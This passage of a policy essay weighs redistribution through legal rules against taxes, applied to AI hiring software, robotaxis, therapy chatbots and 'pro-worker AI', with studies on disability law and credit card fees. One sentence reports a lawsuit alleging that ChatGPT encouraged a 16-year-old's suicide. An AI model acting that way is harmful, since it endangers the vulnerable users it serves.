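Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose a rule costs richer people $110. Poorer people receive $100 of it, and the other $10 is wasted on precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. If a $110 tax replaces the rule, richer people keep as much of their earnings as before, so they have the same reason to work. Poorer people still get $100, and the government has $10 left over to make both groups better off.

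Kaplow and Shavell argued that redistribution discourages work however the government does it. They were replying to the many legal scholars who had assumed that rules could do some of the redistributing because high taxes discourage people from earning more. If a high earner pays 30 percent in tax and loses another 1 percent of her income to a rule, she keeps 69 cents of each extra dollar, the same as under a 31 percent tax. The rule discourages her from working as much as the higher tax would, and it also creates waste that the tax doesn't.

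Taxes also redistribute money more precisely than legal rules do. *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000) gives the example of a law that makes rich yacht owners pay extra damages when they hit small fishing boats. The extra money would reach only the fishermen whose boats a yacht happened to hit. A rule that favors everyone who complains about hiring software would also be imprecise, because it would help a rejected executive as much as the accounts clerk.

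Kaplow and Shavell object to giving profits a low weight, or lowering the standard of proof, merely because applicants tend to be poorer than shareholders. They still want the yacht owner to pay for the damage, because otherwise he will be careless. A duty to fix hiring software would pass their test if the repair cost less than the harm it prevented. So would putting the burden of proof on the employer because it holds the records.

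### Replies to the tax argument

The legislature may never enact the tax, and officials who rely on it would then leave poorer people with the losses. Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution For Realists*, argues that voters judge different areas of policy separately. Many oppose heavy redistribution through taxes, because they think people own what they earn, but support it in transportation, housing or food. He estimates that the US tax code is only about one-ninth as redistributive as it would have to be to achieve the right amount of redistribution by itself. That figure depends on his view of how much redistribution is right, but voters' opposition to redistributive taxes is a problem even if he is wrong about the amount.

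Kaplow and Shavell anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that courts could redistribute much money without being noticed by legislators, who could presumably undo it. This answer is weaker when legislators write the protective rule themselves. If Liscow is right about voters, the same Congress could pass a law protecting job applicants but vote down a tax that would help them more.

People may also respond to rules and taxes differently. *Behavioral Economics Analysis of Redistributive Legal Rules* (Jolls, 1998) compares a $10,000 tax with a 2 percent chance of paying an extra $500,000 in damages after an accident. The average cost is the same, but most people think they are less likely than others to have an accident, so the tax may discourage work more than the threat of damages would. People may also think of damages as the price of an accident instead of a deduction from their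 pay. Jolls acknowledged that nobody had the evidence to settle the matter. Her argument concerns individuals and accidents between strangers, so it gives little support to rules for AI companies, which can hire people to calculate their legal risks.

Another reply is that efficiency can favor the rich. In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), Liscow imagines a city that can build neighborhood parks for $1 million each. A rich neighborhood would pay $2 million and a poor one only $500,000, although both would enjoy a park equally. An efficient city builds a park only in the rich neighborhood. An AI regulator that valued safeguards by what users would pay for them could likewise put corporate subscribers ahead of people who use a free chatbot.

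Kaplow and Shavell would build the park and tax the rich neighborhood to compensate the poor one. Liscow assumes the poor neighborhood does not get this compensation, though he calls this an open question. He also finds no such bias when only money is at stake, since a dollar of lost profit is worth a dollar to any business owner, rich or poor.

Some harms have little to do with income. The software that rejected the clerk could also reject a wealthy lawyer with the same illness, and a tax refund would not give either of them a fair chance at the job. Kaplow and Shavell confined their argument to the overall distribution of income and set aside what particular people deserve. Their case against protective rules is therefore stronger for rules about prices than for rules about discrimination or physical danger.

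### How costs return to the people protected

A company may raise prices to cover the cost of protecting its customers. Suppose a law requires providers of AI assistants to compensate users for costly errors, which adds $4 a month to the cost of serving each user. If every provider raises its price by $4, users are in effect buying insurance. They gain if it is worth more than $4 a month to them and lose if it is worth less. Either way, users pay for the protection rather than the company, but the law could still help people who could not judge how often the assistant made mistakes.

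Employers can pass the cost of protecting workers on to those workers through lower wages. In the 1970s, several American states required health insurance to cover childbirth as fully as other conditions. The economist Jonathan Gruber found in 1994 that the women most likely to benefit kept their jobs, but their pay fell by roughly what the coverage cost.

If a law protects a group of workers and stops employers from cutting their wages, employers may hire fewer of them. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which took effect in July 1992, bans discrimination against disabled people in hiring, firing and pay. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as wheelchair access or special equipment. *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (Acemoglu and Angrist, 2001) used a national survey from 1988 to 1997 to compare changes in the weeks worked by disabled and nondisabled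 people.

After the law, disabled men aged 21 to 39 worked fewer weeks relative to nondisabled men of the same age. The relative drop was 1.4 weeks in 1993 and 2.9 weeks in 1995. For disabled women of that age, it was 2.8 weeks in 1992 and 5 weeks in 1994. The drop was smaller for older men, and older women showed no clear effect. Pay did not clearly change, which fits a law that requires equal pay.

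Acemoglu and Angrist made what they called educated guesses about the cost of the law. They put accommodations at about $23 a week per disabled worker and the risk of lawsuits at $1.50 to $12, which together would raise the cost of employing someone who earned $365 a week by 6 to 10 percent. Hiring of younger disabled people fell, but disabled workers did not clearly lose or leave their jobs less often. About 63 percent of complaints under the law concerned dismissals and only 9 percent hiring, so hiring a disabled worker exposed an employer to more legal risk than rejecting one.

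More people were receiving disability benefits in the same years, which could also explain why fewer worked. But that increase began in 1989, before the drop in work, and most of the estimated effect for younger people remained after adjusting for it. The decline also seemed larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, many of which were exempt. *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, a later paper by Jolls and J. J. Prescott, compares states and attributes the later part of the decline to other causes. The evidence that the law reduced employment is therefore stronger for its first years than for the long run.

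With credit cards, the protected group kept its gains. In 2009 Congress restricted several fees on consumer credit cards, including fees for exceeding a credit limit. Banks warned that they would have to raise interest rates or lend less. The law did not cover small-business cards, although the same banks issued them and screened applicants in much the same way.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, compared the two kinds of card using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks. Annual fees on consumer cards fell by an amount equal to 1.6 percent of the average balance. That saved people with low credit scores about $58 per account and everyone else about $8. The estimated national saving was $11.9 billion a year.

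The team found no sign that banks made up the lost fees through higher interest or smaller credit limits. Its best estimate was that banks recovered about none of the loss, but the data could rule out only a recovery of more than 61 percent. The study covered just over two years after the main rules took effect, too little time to see whether banks would leave the market or invest less.

Another part of the same law limited banks' ability to raise a customer's interest rate after learning more about her. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) finds that prices fell for riskier customers but rose for others. Among borrowers with poor credit, over 30 percent of the safest were unwilling to pay the new price. Consumers gained overall, but some of these safer borrowers effectively lost access to a card so that others could have a cheaper one.

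Agarwal and colleagues explain that a limit on fees can bring customers lasting savings only if competition is weak and customers overlook some charges. If competition has already forced a bank's total charges down to its costs, the bank must raise another price to replace a lost fee. If customers notice every fee, cutting one and raising another changes nothing. Employers under the disability law could instead avoid the cost by hiring people without disabilities.

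This comparison is encouraging for the clerk. In Acemoglu and Angrist's theory, a law that lets rejected applicants sue works like a subsidy for hiring, because it makes rejecting them riskier. A law that protects people only after they are hired discourages hiring them. Employers could still get around a law for applicants by recruiting through personal contacts, so that fewer people with gaps in their résumés apply.

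### Drivers, passengers and pedestrians

Weaker parties have conflicting interests in driverless vehicles. Drivers could lose their jobs, but passengers might get cheaper rides and fewer people might die on the roads.

The safety record of robotaxis is good but still short. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its count, they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so 127 million miles is too few to measure deaths reliably. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

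City taxis are poor evidence about heavy trucks, the subject of most bills that unions support. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported both as a way to protect jobs and other road users. Governor Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 the union backed another California bill, which would restrict driverless deliveries. The same year, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, proposed a federal law to let self-driving trucks cross state lines with nobody on board.

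An invented example shows the losses such a requirement could cause. Suppose a state has 10,000 taxi drivers who each earn $50,000 a year. Each year they drive 500 million miles and provide 50 million rides, and six people die in crashes involving their cars. Driverless taxis would prevent five of those deaths and save $500 million in wages each year. They would cost $300 million more to run, leaving a net saving of $200 million, or $4 a ride.

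A 1993 study of layoffs in Pennsylvania found that long-serving workers lost about a quarter of their pay. If the drivers' next jobs also pay a quarter less, they lose $125 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so preventing five is worth $65 million. If the taxi companies pass on their $200 million in savings, the public gains $265 million and the drivers lose $125 million. If the companies keep the $200 million as profit, the agency should approve the change only if its profit weight is above 0.3.

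Requiring a human operator in every taxi would make the switch pointless, because companies would have to pay for both the driver and the technology. The drivers would keep their jobs, passengers would pay $4 more per ride, and five more people would die each year. On these figures, it would be better to allow driverless taxis and charge $2.50 per ride to replace the drivers' lost pay in full. Passengers would still save $1.50. This applies Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning to a case in which the losers are easy to find.

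Drivers have reason to distrust a promise of compensation. The main federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let it lapse. A law could address this by making companies pay into a fund before they get a permit. The benefits to passengers are also uncertain. In a 2025 comparison by the price-tracking app Obi, an average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo and about $15 with Uber or Lyft. Until fares fall, the case for driverless taxis depends mainly on safety.

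### Clients and professions

Limits on AI in therapy and law raise a similar conflict, although the workers they protect are often better off than the customers. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state's association of social workers supported the law.

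Chatbots can endanger clients. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. But a ban also affects people who have no other help. In a trial published that year, Dartmouth researchers gave 106 adults a chatbot designed for therapy while another 104 waited. After four weeks, users with depression had seen their symptoms fall by about half on average, far more than in the waiting group. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result does not show that an ordinary chatbot would be safe.

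The Illinois law bans therapy chatbots whether or not they have been tested. If its only aim were to protect clients, it could allow chatbots that pass a trial and hand emergencies to a person. Without that exception, the ban also protects therapists from competition, whether or not legislators intended it to.

The Federal Trade Commission took a narrower approach to legal advice. It accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its software was as good as a human lawyer. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence, but it did not have to hire lawyers to keep selling its product. That matters to poorer clients, because for most of them the alternative to the software would be no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans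 got no help or too little help with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

### When a protected group captures the agency

A group that a law protects can capture the agency that enforces it, for the same reason companies can. In the taxi example, each driver would lose $12,500 a year and each passenger only $4 a ride, so the drivers are more likely to organize, attend hearings and remember how officials voted. If the agency's mandate also names drivers but not passengers, the drivers can present any demand they make as the agency's duty.

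From 1935, for example, the Interstate Commerce Commission limited the entry of new trucking companies and let existing ones set rates together. Customers paid more, and the Teamsters bargained for a share of the extra money. In 1980 the union joined the trucking companies in opposing deregulation. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1987 that unionized truck drivers had earned about 50 percent more than non-union drivers before deregulation, and less than 30 percent more afterward. The rules had protected unionized drivers at the expense of customers and of people who might have driven for new companies.

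Professional boards are even more exposed, because legislatures often let the profession fill the seats. In North Carolina, practicing dentists dominated the board that regulated dentistry. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board ordered them to stop, although most of the complaints came from dentists and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people in the business it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

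A legislature can reduce this risk by giving rival weaker parties comparable rights. If drivers have a publicly funded advocate before a taxi regulator, passengers and pedestrians should have one too. The legislature can also make the agency publish an estimate of what each restriction costs people outside the protected group. Neither remedy requires the agency to give up its duty to protect drivers.

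### The argument over "pro-worker AI"

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to steer AI toward tools that make workers more valuable and away from those that only replace them. In 2023 they proposed making employers' taxes on workers and machines more equal, giving workers a voice in how companies use AI, and funding research on tools that complement human skills. In a later version of the proposal, they defined pro-worker technology as technology that raises the value of human capabilities and expertise, according to the American Enterprise Institute post *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026).

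The post summarizes an objection by the economist Joshua Gans. Experts are paid well partly because their expertise is scarce, so a tool that spreads it can help most workers while reducing the pay of those who already had it. Universal schooling reduced the pay of people who could read when few others could, so even schooling would have mixed effects under the proposed definition.

Suppose a repair company has 100 technicians who can diagnose a faulty heat pump and earn $45 an hour, and 900 helpers who cannot and earn $25. An AI tool teaches the helpers to diagnose the pumps. Their pay rises to $31, and the technicians' pay falls to $39. In total, the helpers gain $5,400 an hour and the technicians lose $600. An agency with a duty to protect the value of expertise might oppose the tool, and so might a union if the technicians ran it.

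Gans's objection is a serious problem for the definition but not for the whole proposal. A legislature could define pro-worker AI by its effect on the pay of most workers, or of the lowest-paid, and the tool would then qualify. The legislature would still have to admit that it had chosen the helpers over the technicians. If the legislature didn't choose, a regulator with a duty to protect "workers" would have to, probably after hearing mostly from the technicians.

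AEI also asks what market failure would justify steering AI, and argues that officials cannot predict which tools will create jobs. It points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. That pattern held for decades, but the number of tellers has since fallen sharply as customers moved online. As for the market failure, Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that the US tax system took more than 25 percent of what employers spent on labor but only about 5 percent of the return on equipment and software. If so, a company may replace a worker with a machine that is no better, just to save tax. Taxing labor and equipment more equally would help workers without requiring officials to decide which tools are good for them.

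### How to rank competing claims

Kilic, in *We Need a Worker-Centric Approach to AI Policy* (2024), wants AI policy to rank workers above shareholders, companies and consumers. She argues that policymakers have long judged technology by what it does for people as consumers, and that organized workers can win better terms, as Hollywood's writers and actors did in 2023. Her complaint about who has had influence is reasonable. But a fixed rule of putting workers first would favor a well-paid technician over a poor patient, and it cannot resolve cases where one group of workers gains at another's expense.

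Another approach ranks claims by the severity of the harm. A death would come before a lost job, and a lost job before a higher fare. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view with the example of a man trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions. Scanlon thought the station should do so however many people were watching, because their small losses do not add up to a reason to leave him in pain. By this reasoning, no number of $4 savings could justify taking away a driver's living.

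But ranking by severity gives different answers before and after the harm occurs. If the state in the taxi example has five million residents, human drivers expose each of them to an extra risk of death of one in a million per year. That is a small harm to any one resident, whereas each driver is almost certain to lose $12,500 a year. But by the end of the year, about five residents will have died. A regulator might side with the drivers if it compares risks, but it would side with the people who would have died if it compares outcomes. Safety agencies usually count expected deaths, which treats a small risk to many people as seriously as a large risk to a few.

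Legislators could instead tell the agency to help the worst-off first. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the repair company example, this rule favors the helpers. It gives no clear answer for the taxis, because some passengers earn half as much as the drivers and others earn ten times as much. An agency rarely knows the incomes of the people its rules affect, which is the imprecision Kaplow and Shavell complained about.

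Elected officials have the best claim to settle such conflicts, because voters can remove them and they can compensate the losers, which agencies usually can't do. But they are also open to pressure from whichever group is best organized, and they may disagree with each other, as when California's legislature twice passed bills requiring human operators and the governor vetoed both. If a legislature avoids the question by telling an agency to protect "the public", the agency's staff will still have to rank the claims, but voters will find it harder to see who made the choice.

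A legislature can set the order of priority without deciding each case. For driverless taxis, it could put deaths and serious injuries first, require independent evidence that the vehicles reduce them, and make companies pay into the drivers' fund before they carry passengers. The agency would then have to judge whether the safety evidence was good enough and the fund large enough, but it would not have to weigh fares against drivers' jobs.
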